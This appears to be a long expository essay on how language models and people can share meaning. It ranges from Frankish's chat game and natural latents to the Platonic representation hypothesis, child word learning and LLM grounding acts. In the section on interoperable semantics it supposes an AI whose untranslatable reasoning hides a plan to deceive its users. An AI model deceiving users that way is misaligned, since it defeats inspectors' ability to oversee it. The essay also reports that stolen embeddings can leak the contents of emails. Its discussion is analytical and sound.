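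Cappelen and Dever are more persuasive about derived meaning. Alex, a woman in one of their examples, can think about the colours of quarks only because she learned the words from other people. If that makes the content of her thought derived, then a belief can have derived content. Someone might object that Alex's thoughts are her own because she could choose to use a word in a new sense, but they reply that a model can do this on request. The "Orvane" example goes slightly further, since the chatbot gave a use to a word that had none.

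Frankish (2024) accepts part of this picture in *What are large language models doing?* He adopts Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief if attributing the belief helps to predict its behaviour in a way that no other practical method does. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac married, and it named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then said that the bride was there on the day of the wedding, and recommended the town to an imaginary Balzac fan who wanted to visit the place where he had married. The only practical way to predict these answers was to attribute to ChatGPT a belief about the wedding. But in another trial, it said that Balzac had married in Paris.

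People inform and warn one another because they have needs that they can't meet alone. Frankish sees no such needs in a language model, so he attributes a single basic desire to it, to play what he calls the chat game. A player receives text and must reply in a way that would count as cooperative in human conversation. Similarly, a chess computer can be said to want to play chess and, for that purpose, to capture a bishop. On this account, a language model has millions of beliefs but never asserts, advises or apologises. Frankish calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have almost no desires.

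Frankish's account may still leave room for naming. Always using "Orvane" for the same tower is a good move in the chat game, so the chatbot could want to do that for the sake of the game, just as the chess computer wants the bishop. It would then refer to the tower without trying to tell anyone about it. But Frankish also considers a reading on which the chatbot has beliefs only about sentences, such as the belief that "The flag is on Orvane" is a good thing to write. He suspects that both readings predict the same behaviour and differ only in wording. If so, behaviour in the chat game can't settle whether the chatbot has any thought about the tower.

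Frankish credits people with more desires than chatbots because people's words fit into a wide range of other behaviour. In 2024 he could reasonably say that a chatbot's words did not. An agent that edits files, runs tests and reports its changes does have other behaviour that its words can fit. It may still lack needs, but an observer could find that a desire to repair the program predicts more of its behaviour than a desire to chat would.

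### Does natural language need grounding?

All these positions assume that something must connect a model's words to the world. Gubelmann (2024) rejects this assumption in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*. He traces the symbol grounding problem to the computational theory of mind, which treats thinking as the processing of symbols in the head and so has to explain what those symbols stand for. He argues that a language model, which uses the words of a natural language, would face this problem only if we adopted a questionable theory of what those words mean or supposed that the model thinks in an inner language. He considers neither rational.

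His title points to norms of use as the alternative. If a word has meaning because people treat some uses as correct and others as mistakes, "Orvane" easily qualifies, and no one has to find a further link between the word and the tower. After the first few messages, putting Orvane on the right would be a mistake, and the user could correct the chatbot.

This removes the problem for sentences more convincingly than for internal states. Researchers who say that an activation represents Texas still have to explain what makes it about Texas, whether or not the model thinks in anything like a language. Norms also raise the question of whether the chatbot follows the rule for "Orvane" or only behaves as the rule requires. The user could learn more by insisting, wrongly, that Orvane had been the right-hand tower all along. If the chatbot pointed out her mistake, it would be treating its earlier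 use of the name as a standard, but if it agreed with whatever she said, the only standard would be hers.

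## When can two minds with different internal workings share a concept?

The user and the chatbot could agree on what "Orvane" named because the drawing had only three towers. Agreeing on a kind of thing is harder. Suppose a customer in a foreign bar points to an unfamiliar drink on another table and says, "One of those, please." The bartender points to a picture on the menu, the customer nods, and the right kind of drink arrives.

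When a customer points at a drink and asks for "one of those", the bartender usually brings the right kind, though pointing alone shouldn't be enough to identify it. Suppose drinks differ in only ten yes-or-no properties, such as whether they are blue or contain alcohol. There are then 1,024 possible drinks and 2¹⁰²⁴ (a 309-digit number) ways to divide them into "one of those" and everything else. Pointing at one drink rules out only half of these divisions. If the customer sorted drinks by colour and the bartender sorted them by strength, a customer who wanted a blue drink might get a pink one. This rarely happens, so the two must have had much the same short list of candidate kinds before the customer pointed.

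Two people may have the same short list because they have similar brains and have had similar experiences. That explanation doesn't apply to a person and a machine. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that a second agent can express the first agent's concept, however the second agent works inside.

### The theorem

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same surroundings. Both models cover two observations, X₁ and X₂, and each explains them with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that helps to predict what the agent observes. Alice's is Λᴬ and Bob's is Λᴮ. The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is agreement on observables, which means that both models give every pair of observations the same probability:

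P(X₁, X₂ | Alice's model) = P(X₁, X₂ | Bob's model)

The other is mediation. Each agent's latent variable must account for everything the two observations have in common, so that anyone who knows its value learns nothing more about one observation from the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

A latent variable is natural if it also meets a condition called redundancy, which requires that each observation is enough to recover it:

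Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

According to the theorem, Alice can be certain that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is a function of his, a fixed table could convert any value of his variable into the matching value of hers.

For example, suppose two cameras photograph a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off. Each photograph also has an even chance of showing a speck of dust from its camera's lens. If S is the state of the lamp, and N₁ and N₂ represent whether each speck is present, then the photographs are X₁ = (S, N₁) and X₂ = (S, N₂).

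The state of the lamp is natural. Anyone can read it off either photograph, and once they know it, the only thing left to predict in each photograph is a speck unrelated to the other photograph. Suppose Alice's latent variable is instead (S, N₁), the state of the lamp together with the first speck. It satisfies mediation because it determines the whole first photograph, so the second adds no information about the first. It fails redundancy because the second photograph contains no information about the first speck. If Bob's latent variable is just the state of the lamp, he predicts the photographs as well as Alice does, but he can only guess at the first speck and will be wrong half the time.

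### Why it holds

Suppose first that Alice's latent variable is natural. Then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal in her model, and they must be equal in Bob's too, because the two models agree about the observations. Take any value b of Bob's latent variable, and let q be the probability, given b, that f₁(X₁) has some particular value v. Since f₂(X₂) is always the same, its probability of being v is also q. By mediation, the two observations are independent given b, so the probability that both functions equal v is q × q. But they are never different, so that probability is also q. Therefore

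q² = q

and q must be 0 or 1. Each value of Bob's latent variable leaves only one possible value for Alice's, as the theorem requires. In the example, if Bob's latent variable left it open whether the lamp was on, one photograph would still help him predict the other, and he would not have accounted for everything they share.

For the other direction, suppose Alice's latent variable is a function of every latent variable that Bob might use. Bob might use the whole first photograph as his. This satisfies mediation, because someone who knows the first photograph can't learn anything more about it from the second. Alice's latent variable must therefore be a function of the first photograph. Bob might also have used the second photograph, so hers must be a function of that too. This is the redundancy condition, so her latent variable is natural.

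If both agents have natural latent variables, each variable is a function of the other, and they differ only in how the agents label the values. But if only Alice's is natural, the theorem guarantees only that Bob's state carries the information in Alice's variable, which is one of Harding's three tests for representation. Lazy Bob has the lamp's state somewhere in his copy of the photograph, but he may never separate it from the rest or use it for anything. The theorem also doesn't remove Quine's indeterminacy, because a variable for the presence of a rabbit and one for the presence of a rabbit stage always have matching values.

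### Temperature and coins

Few concepts outside mathematics meet these conditions exactly, but the theorem allows for small errors. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a closed container. Redundancy nearly holds because any reasonably large region of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature. Mediation nearly holds because the molecules in distant regions have collided so often that, given the temperature, their detailed movements are almost unrelated. Any agent that predicts such regions equally well, and fully explains what they have in common, must therefore have a state from which someone could work out the temperature, even if the agent has never used a thermometer.

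The approximate theorem measures errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Suppose Λ satisfies mediation with an error of at most ε_med, and each observation leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about another variable Λ′. Then the uncertainty about Λ′ for someone who knows Λ is at most

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell work through a case in which Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats the process with the same coin. Given the coin's bias, the two batches are independent, so ε_med is zero. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, mostly because some coins are nearly fair. The theorem therefore guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty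 about that side. An agent with the concept of bias thus has nearly everything it needs for the coarser concept of which side usually comes up more often.

### Back to the bar

A second version of the theory, which suits the bar example better, replaces probabilities with computer programs. Each drink is represented by a long string of data xᵢ. Λ is a recipe for one kind of drink, and φᵢ describes the details of a particular glass, so that a computer given Λ and φᵢ outputs xᵢ. Mediation now requires the recipe and all the details together to be about as short as the shortest description of the whole set of drinks. Redundancy requires the recipe and suitable details for a single glass to be together about as short as the shortest description of that glass alone.

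The mediation condition means that the recipe must include whatever is relevant to more than one glass. The redundancy condition keeps out any detail that some glass doesn't show, because that detail would make the description of that glass longer than necessary. If the customer and the bartender have each found a recipe that meets both conditions, a short program can convert either recipe into the other.

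When the bar serves several kinds of drink, both people try to sort the glasses into groups so that each group has such a recipe and different groups share no information. At most one such sorting exists, because two glasses must be in the same group if they share information and in different groups if they don't. Pointing at one glass therefore picks out its whole group. The bartender follows that group's recipe with new details, and the customer gets what they expected.

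In a real bar, a beer and a cocktail have things in common, such as being liquids in glasses. The argument works only if both people already know these things and leave them out of the recipes. Both must also find the shortest descriptions, which no program can do in general. So the argument gives an idealised reason why two minds could agree, but it does not show that people agree for this reason.

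Interoperable semantics tries to extend this idea from drinks to language by finding the parts of one mind's model that words can pick out for other minds too. For instance, a falling teacup has nearly the same shape at every moment, and all its particles follow nearly the same path. The shape might therefore be natural across moments, and the path might be natural across particles once the shape is known. Nouns could then stand for clusters of similar shapes, and verbs such as "fall" for clusters of similar paths. Adjectives such as "red" may be harder to share with a machine because they depend more on having particular senses.

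There is still little evidence on when two minds with different internal workings can share a concept. In one test, a standard program sorted 150 iris flowers into groups by four measurements, then did so again from different random starting guesses. Each run's group labels carried about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing one run's label for a flower left about 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other's. The two runs agreed well, but they used the same program and measurements, which a person and a language model would not.

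### When the guarantee fails

A natural latent variable may not exist. Suppose the pictures show only the lamp, and the cameras are faulty enough that the two pictures disagree one time in ten. No informative variable can then be recovered with certainty from each picture separately, so there is no exact natural latent variable. If Alice uses the first picture as her latent variable, the second leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, almost half of the information it contains.

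The agents also have to divide their observations in the same way. In the original example, Alice compares one whole photograph with the other. If Bob instead puts both images of the lamp into one observation and both specks into the other, his two observations have nothing in common, so he needs no latent variable to explain them and could do without a concept of the lamp. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the observations as separate regions of space or time, which different agents might well recognise. This is plausible for teacups but harder to apply to a text-only learner.

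Another strong assumption is that the two agents agree on their predictions. The error bounds allow for small failures of mediation and redundancy, but not for small disagreements about what the agents will observe. The version with programs avoids this problem, but requires both agents to have the same data.

Two agents in the same room have different data because they see the room from different angles. An ideal predictor of its camera's images might use a model so tied to its viewpoint that nothing in the model corresponds to a table as such. People describe the room in ways that don't depend on where they stand, perhaps partly because they need to talk to one another. If so, some of our shared concepts are products of communication, and a theorem that assumes shared observations leaves out part of how we came to share those concepts.

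Critics of interoperable semantics also worry that it ignores concepts that can't be translated. If Alice can translate all of Bob's reasoning except one of the main steps, she still doesn't understand it. In an AI system, the untranslated part might contain a plan to deceive its users. Supporters answer that researchers need to understand shareable concepts first, and that machines may not use many others. This answer is reasonable if the goal is to explain how language works, but it is a poor one for an inspector, who should treat whatever she can't translate as unfinished work.

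Finally, which distinctions matter to an agent depends on what it wants. A customer with a nut allergy has good reason to sort drinks by whether they contain nuts, even if this division hardly shortens anyone's description of the drinks.

### Do trained networks converge?

Networks might come to share concepts in practice, whether or not theory guarantees it. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data, for different tasks, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They named the idea after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are different kinds of shadow of the same world.

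A vision model and a language model have different internal vectors, which can't be compared directly. Huh and colleagues instead compared which items had similar vectors within each model. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the closest vectors in the vision model, and for its caption, the ten other captions with the closest vectors in the language model. The score is the average fraction of pictures in the first list whose captions are in the second. Language models that predicted text better generally scored higher, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or fewer than two matches in ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, the more capable ones also resembled one another more.

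Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why networks' representations converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better able to find the best one, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. They also prove that certain idealised learners would converge if every observation captured everything about the event behind it, but real observations don't. A caption can't fully convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and a photograph can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech." As one would expect, language and vision models' representations matched more closely when the captions were more detailed.

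Huh and colleagues infer that, if the hypothesis is right, a language model would achieve some grounding in the visual world without being trained on images. But a match between two sets of relations doesn't determine what either set is about, as the example of the libraries on Earth and Twin Earth showed.

### What the similarity scores measure

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to the world. On some measures, vectors with more numbers in them score higher even when the numbers are random. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times, recorded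 the best score each time, and counted only how far the real pairing's score exceeded the shuffled ones.

After this correction, most of the apparent trend in measures of overall similarity disappeared. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure, but stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by the overlap of nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks' representations are becoming more alike in which things are close to each other, but not in how close they are.

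You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that the match between models extends beyond small neighbourhoods. For each model, they linked all the items into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then counted how many links two models had in common. This overlap depends on the layout of the whole collection, and it also rose with ability after the correction. The trend weakened when they required the lengths of the links to match too. So models converge mostly on which items are next to each other, on both small and large scales.

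Researchers disagree about how fine the pattern is. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the agreement score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind kept their agreement as the collection grew, so its size alone doesn't explain the fall. In the larger collection, a vision model given a photograph of a car might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model given the photograph's caption might pick a caption about the same make. Both choices are sensible, but they don't match. Koepke and colleagues also found that, among newer language models, better ones no longer scored higher. They concluded that vision and language models share broad categories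 but organise the details differently.

A shared broad category would still be enough for many purposes. A person and a language model that both distinguish cars from boats can talk about traffic, even if they disagree about which two cars are most alike.

### Two views of one scene

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) argues that how a network learns matters more than its size. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns to give the two inputs in each training pair similar vectors while keeping its vectors as a whole well spread out.

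They prove that if one network learns from pictures and another from text, and the pairs link the same states of the world in both cases, the two learn the same representation up to a rotation:

f_picture(x) = Q · f_text(y)

Here x and y are a picture and a text about the same scene, and Q is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) that doesn't depend on the scene. The proof is that both networks solve the same mathematical problem in different coordinates, so if its solution is unique apart from rotation, both must find it. This assumes an idealised world in which each picture or text identifies its scene, but an ordinary caption doesn't.

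The two items in a training pair should share the scene they describe but not incidental details such as wording, as when two people caption the same photograph. Two damaged copies of one caption also share their wording, so a network may use part of its vector to record that wording, which no picture contains. Independent views help a learner separate what belongs to the world from what belongs to one observation. Balestriero and LeCun show that next-token prediction amounts to learning from the worse kind of pair, because the beginning and the continuation of a document share an author's style.

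Their experiments support this. A text network with 109 million parameters, trained on good pairs, scored 0.184 for agreement with a vision model. The best language model they tested, about 660 times larger, scored 0.154. Both figures come from the original test with 1,024 pictures, so they don't resolve Koepke and colleagues' doubts about detail. But they suggest that the modest agreement between language models and vision models results partly from training on next-token prediction, rather than from a limit on what can be learned from text.

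Networks might encode the same things and still use them differently. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests this by finding, for each word, the internal vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, also approximately mapped one model's vectors onto another's for the remaining words. When the researchers rotated a word's vector into the part of an image generator that takes in text, the object in the generated picture changed. This is better evidence of a shared concept than a similarity score, because the receiving network used the vector appropriately.

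Even a perfect match between two networks' representations wouldn't show whether both represented rain or "rain or sprinklers". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this problem against the Platonic hypothesis and objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers don't yet agree on what the representations are converging towards, and the similarity they measure depends on their data as well as on the models.

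### Translating without a dictionary

If two networks arrange their vectors in the same pattern, it might be possible to translate between them without knowing any matching pairs of vectors. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* for networks that turn a passage of text into one vector, called an embedding. Their method, vec2vec, used a million embeddings from each of two networks, which were given different passages.

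The method learns to translate in both directions through a space common to both networks. One part of the training rewards translations that a separate network can't distinguish from genuine embeddings. Another requires an embedding translated there and back to return to where it started. A third preserves the relations between embeddings, so passages that were close together stay close. When the researchers removed either of the last two requirements, the method failed.

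Jha and colleagues tested their method by translating an embedding and checking whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates came from the same passage. Between text-only networks, it did 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Many of these networks had such different vector spaces that comparing their embeddings without translation worked no better than guessing. Accuracy varied more on medical records, from 1 to 100 per cent, and in translations to or from CLIP, which had also learned from pictures, from 0 to 72 per cent. For one pair, reducing the training data from one network to 10,000 embeddings lowered accuracy from about 92 per cent to 1 per cent. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

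The success is also worrying, because someone who steals a database of embeddings could learn about the documents they were made from. For some pairs of networks, the researchers extracted information from the embeddings of as many as 80 per cent of the company emails in a sample.

It also weakens one lesson people might draw from the swapped cities. Unlike the map of four identical towns, the patterns these networks learn seem irregular enough for a method to find the right fit. Balestriero and LeCun show that averages and correlations alone can't determine the rotation between two of their idealised networks. As many matched pairs as there are dimensions are generally enough to determine it, and finer features of the pattern can sometimes replace the pairs. With no matched pairs, their text network helped a vision network identify pictures of 100 kinds of object. The right name was among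 its top five guesses 64 per cent of the time, compared with at most 56 per cent for the language models in the same test.

Researchers had earlier found that word vectors from different human languages also match after a rotation, and that this rotation can be found without any translated words. This works partly because people everywhere talk about many of the same things. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask whether anyone could translate the messages of another intelligent species without parallel texts, when the species may talk about different things and its messages may not be structured like a human language.

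"A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication" uses simplified models of language to prove bounds on how many messages a translator would need if it had no example translations. It concludes that translating animal communication may be feasible if the animals' system is complex enough. A rough calculation shows how this could work. Suppose there are a million wrong ways to translate the messages into English, and each turns one message in ten into obvious nonsense. The chance that a particular wrong translation makes sense of 200 independent messages is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. The chance that any of the million does so is below one in a thousand. A simple system with only a handful of calls would be harder to translate, because many sensible translations could fit it.

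The calculation depends on recognising nonsense, so a translator needs some idea of what the animals would plausibly say. An animal that lives by smell or echoes might say things that are ordinary to it but sound absurd in English, and a translator who rejected absurdities would then throw out the right translation.

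## What must speaker and learner share, and do language models establish it?

A toddler learning the word "ball" has an easier task than someone translating an unknown animal's messages. She can see what her parents are talking about, and they notice much the same things as she does. She can also test a guess by reaching for something and watching how they react. A chatbot and its user share much less at the start, so they have to work out more of what the other means through conversation.

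### Learning a word from several scenes

Suppose the child hears "ball" on three occasions, with three things in view each time.

| Scene | Things in view | What "ball" could still name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ball, cup, dog | The ball, the cup or the dog |
| 2 | Ball, cup, shoe | The ball or the cup |
| 3 | Ball, dog, spoon | The ball |

Psychologists call this cross-situational word learning. Elimination works here because the ball was present every time, but parents also talk about absent things. If the child next hears "Where's the ball?" with only the shoe and the spoon in view, strict elimination leaves no candidate for the word's meaning. Counting how often each object is present works better, because the ball has been there three times out of four and nothing else more than twice.

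*What have we learned from 15 years of research*, a review of this work, describes two main accounts of how people learn words this way. In the first, a learner gradually strengthens the links between a word and everything in view, and settles on whatever appears with the word most often. In the second, she makes a single guess and keeps it until a scene contradicts it. A child who first guessed that "ball" meant the cup would keep the guess in the second scene and drop it in the third.

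Either way, more scenes like these won't rule out the ball's colour or its front half, because both were in view each time. As with the drinks in the bar, she and her parents need to start from a similar short list of possible meanings.

Children also use other people's attention to narrow the choice. *Grounding Word Learning in Space* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Dare Baldwin showed children two unfamiliar objects, one on each side of a table, and then hid each in its own bucket. The experimenter looked into one bucket and said "Modi!", but took out the object from the other bucket first. A child who linked the word to the next thing she saw would have chosen wrongly. When asked for the modi, children reliably picked the object from the bucket the experimenter had looked into. Baldwin concluded that they had worked out which object the speaker meant. But each object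 had stayed on its own side of the table, so the children may simply have linked the word to the side the experimenter was facing.

Another of Baldwin's experiments, described in *Can We Dissociate Contingency Learning from Social Learning in Word Acquisition*, is harder to explain that way. Children learned a new word from an adult who was looking at the object with them, but not from a hidden adult who seemed to be on the phone.

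According to *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, joint attention requires people to look at the same thing and each acknowledge that they are sharing it, for example with a glance or a smile. Children who do more of this tend to have larger vocabularies, but *Do the Eyes Have It?*, a review of the research on eye gaze, points out that most of the evidence is correlational. Parents may simply share attention more with children who already talk.

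### Davidson's triangle

Davidson, whose interpreter worked out what Kurt meant by "Es regnet", later argued that such shared situations not only help people learn words but also help determine what a thought is about. He called this process triangulation.

He began with the problem that causal chains have many links. When a child says "table" in front of a table, the causes of her remark include the table, the light reaching her eyes and the pattern on her retina. An adult watching her also responds to tables, and notices that she makes similar sounds whenever one is nearby. The causal chains leading to their two responses both include the table but pass through different retinas, and the word is about the cause they share.

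The other person also makes mistakes possible. If the child says "table" in front of a bed, the adult reacts unexpectedly, and the child can discover that something is wrong. Davidson held that a creature can't have beliefs unless it grasps that a belief may be false, and he saw no way for a creature to acquire that idea alone. He didn't think the triangle was sufficient, since two monkeys can react to a snake and to each other's alarm without having beliefs about snakes. He thought the two creatures must also communicate in a language.

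Triangulation explains why "table" isn't about light. It helps less with Quine's problem, because the two causal chains also meet at the table's front surface and at the present stage of its existence. The explanation may also be circular, because to notice that an adult is reacting to the same table, the child seems to need a thought about the table already. Davidson could answer that thought and communication develop together, but this gives up on explaining one in terms of the other. Anyone who accepts that a cell can represent an edge because of the cell's function will deny that every representation needs a second creature. The argument is more plausible as an account of beliefs that the believer can recognise as mistaken.

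A chatbot talking with a user comes closer to meeting Davidson's conditions when both can respond to the same object as well as to each other. If they are discussing Paris, both sides' words depend on the city through long chains of other people's reports, but at the time they are responding only to each other. Suppose instead that the user sends a photograph of a houseplant with brown spots, and the chatbot suggests a fungus. She says the spots look raised, and at the chatbot's suggestion she turns a leaf over and sends another picture, which shows insects. Both are now responding to the plant and to each other, although the chatbot has access to the plant only through her camera. A robot that could turn the leaf over itself would come closer still to meeting the conditions.

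The condition about error is harder to assess. As with "Orvane", the user could find out more by raising a false objection. If the chatbot would have stopped calling the object a fungus whatever she said, and not because the second picture shows legs, then the object plays no part in the correction, and the triangle has only two corners, the user and the chatbot.

### A network that learned from one child's view

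Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much a learner can pick up from the scenes alone, without following anyone's gaze, in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. They used recordings from a camera that one child wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video covered about 1 per cent of his waking life in that period and yielded 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

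Their network turned each frame and each utterance into a vector. Training brought the vectors of a frame and an utterance from the same moment closer together and pushed mismatched ones apart. If vᵢ is the vector for a frame and uⱼ the vector for an utterance in the same batch, the network's probability that frame i belongs with utterance i is

p(i) = exp(vᵢ · uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ · uⱼ / τ)

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the network separates good matches from poor ones. Training raises this probability, and also the corresponding one for finding the right frame given an utterance. This is a version of cross-situational learning, with adjustable vectors in place of a tally of words and objects.

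The researchers then gave the network a word and asked it to pick the matching frame from four taken from the child's world. Across 22 words, it was right 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When they shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, accuracy fell to 26.7 per cent. CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images, scored 66.7 per cent. So the network had learned from words and sights occurring together, and on these familiar scenes it came close to a system trained on far more data.

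The network did much worse on photographs of single objects against a white background, scoring 34.7 per cent across 64 words, while CLIP was almost perfect. One of its mistakes shows the limits of learning from co-occurrence. It associated "hand" with sand because the adults mostly said "hand" when the child was playing in sand. A child has other evidence to help her avoid this mistake, such as someone taking hold of her hand.

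The network also benefited indirectly from social cues, because the child had chosen where to look and the adults had often talked about whatever held his attention. Vong and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that their network, unlike a child, was trained on still frames, received transcripts instead of speech, and went through the same recordings many times.

Vong and Lake (2026) later tested some of these weaknesses in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*. They used automatic transcripts to train separate networks on recordings from three children, including the original one. On 41 words, tested with videos kept out of training, the best networks scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent. The method therefore works for more than one unusual child, but its success depends on how closely the speech matches what is on camera. The child whose network did worst had parents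 who often discussed things off camera. On the white-background photographs, the networks for the two new children scored only 30 and 28 per cent.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objected in 2025 that a network that cycles through its data hundreds of times is little evidence of how children learn. In response, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, presented the original child's recordings once, in order. The earlier training method then scored 27.5 per cent, barely above chance. Their own method, which divided the video into events and replayed stored parts of it, scored 43.4 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent for repeated training on shuffled data. This answers Bowers only in part, because the network could store more than half of the video and processed each item about six times.

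Most utterances may not give children a clear example of what the words mean. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, used CLIP to score how well each utterance matched what 19 children could see as they heard it. Only about 13 per cent of adults' utterances matched closely, with families ranging from roughly 8 to 16 per cent. One low-scoring remark was a promise of cows on a future trip to Ohio. The scores are rough, since an offer to fetch a fork can score well in a kitchen with no fork in sight. Still, they suggest that a learner who relied on hearing words and seeing their referents at the same time would have to ignore most of what she heard, which makes a speaker's gaze and gestures more valuable.

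### What a request adds to the common ground

Speakers who share a vocabulary still have to work out what each remark means in context. Suppose someone has a budget review on Wednesday and a dentist's appointment on Thursday. On Monday she tells her digital assistant, "Move it to Friday." Her words alone don't determine which appointment she means, or whether she means this Friday or the next.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker described what conversation does in such cases. The common ground is everything the participants take for granted and take each other to take for granted. The context set C contains every possible situation that is compatible with it. When someone asserts p and the others accept it, they drop the situations where p is false:

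C′ = {w in C : p is true in w}

In the example, four situations remain possible after the request, because she may want to move either appointment to either Friday. If the assistant asks "The budget review?" and she says yes, two remain. If it then asks "This Friday, the 12th?" and she agrees, only one remains.

Stalnaker's account describes the result but explains little about how people reach it. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan took up that question in 1991. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises their view that what a speaker presents enters the common ground only when the listener has given enough evidence of understanding it. That evidence may be an "OK", a relevant follow-up question, or continued attention. How much is enough depends on the purpose. A reminder is easy to move back, so the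 assistant could move it and report what it did, but it should ask first if the dentist charges for late changes.

Clark and Brennan also held that people try to minimise their joint effort, not only their own. It usually takes less effort overall for one person to say "Move it to Friday" and the other to ask a quick question than for the first to word a request that rules out every misreading in advance. The same principle explains why, in experiments since the 1960s, pairs who repeatedly discussed the same odd shapes began with long descriptions and ended with brief labels that both accepted.

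Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game*, recorded 18 pairs of strangers doing this in Portal 2, a video game where players solve puzzles by opening doorways between distant surfaces. The players made up names for unfamiliar objects, misread each other's directions because they were facing different ways, and asked when an instruction was unclear. Such corrections are very common. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, cites a study of several languages in which someone started to repair a misunderstanding about every 1.4 minutes. He also cites evidence that people do this less when they know they are talking to an artificial agent, so an assistant can't count on its user to catch every mistake.

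### Do language models check?

Researchers call the questions, acknowledgements and corrections that build common ground "grounding acts". In 2024, Omar Shaikh and colleagues reported that language models produced fewer of them than people did, and tended to respond as if common ground already existed.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared logs of real conversations with OpenAI's models to conversations in which a person played the assistant. The models asked for clarification in 2 per cent of their turns, and their users in 6 per cent. Users also asked roughly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models. The models gave more than the user had asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, compared with 5 per cent for the human assistants.

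The threefold gap in clarification is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares models with their users. The people who played the assistant also asked for clarification in only 2 per cent of turns, though they were handling simpler tasks such as bookings and may have had less to ask about. How often users had to reword or correct a request is a better sign of trouble. They did so in up to 23 per cent of their turns with a model, but in at most 7 per cent with a human assistant. Trouble also tended to continue. In one set of logs, 12 per cent of opening messages showed signs of a misunderstanding, as did 30 per cent of the messages that came right after one with such signs. Early mistakes may cause later ones, or some requests may be hard throughout.

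The same researchers built a test from about 1,700 opening requests, choosing ones for which a trained predictor gave a confident forecast of what the user would do next. A model scored a point if it asked a clarifying or follow-up question where the user was likely to need one, or if it answered where no question was needed. Models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from chance. They nearly always answered when they should, but when a question was needed, they asked the right kind only about 2 per cent of the time. A small Llama model told to ask whenever the predictor forecast trouble scored 54 per cent. This suggests that the models could ask, but their training had made answering the default. The predictor was only modestly better than chance on ordinary conversations, so its forecasts are an uncertain guide to when a question is needed.

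Asking questions is only part of establishing common ground, and a model could learn to ask them as a routine. Poelitz and colleagues therefore used a task that a pair can complete only if they understand each other. One partner saw a pattern of four tiles and described it to the other, who had to build it from 24 similar tiles. Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1 on four puzzles that reused the same tiles. Half of the people were describers and half were builders. In half of the pairs, the describer could also see the builder's progress.

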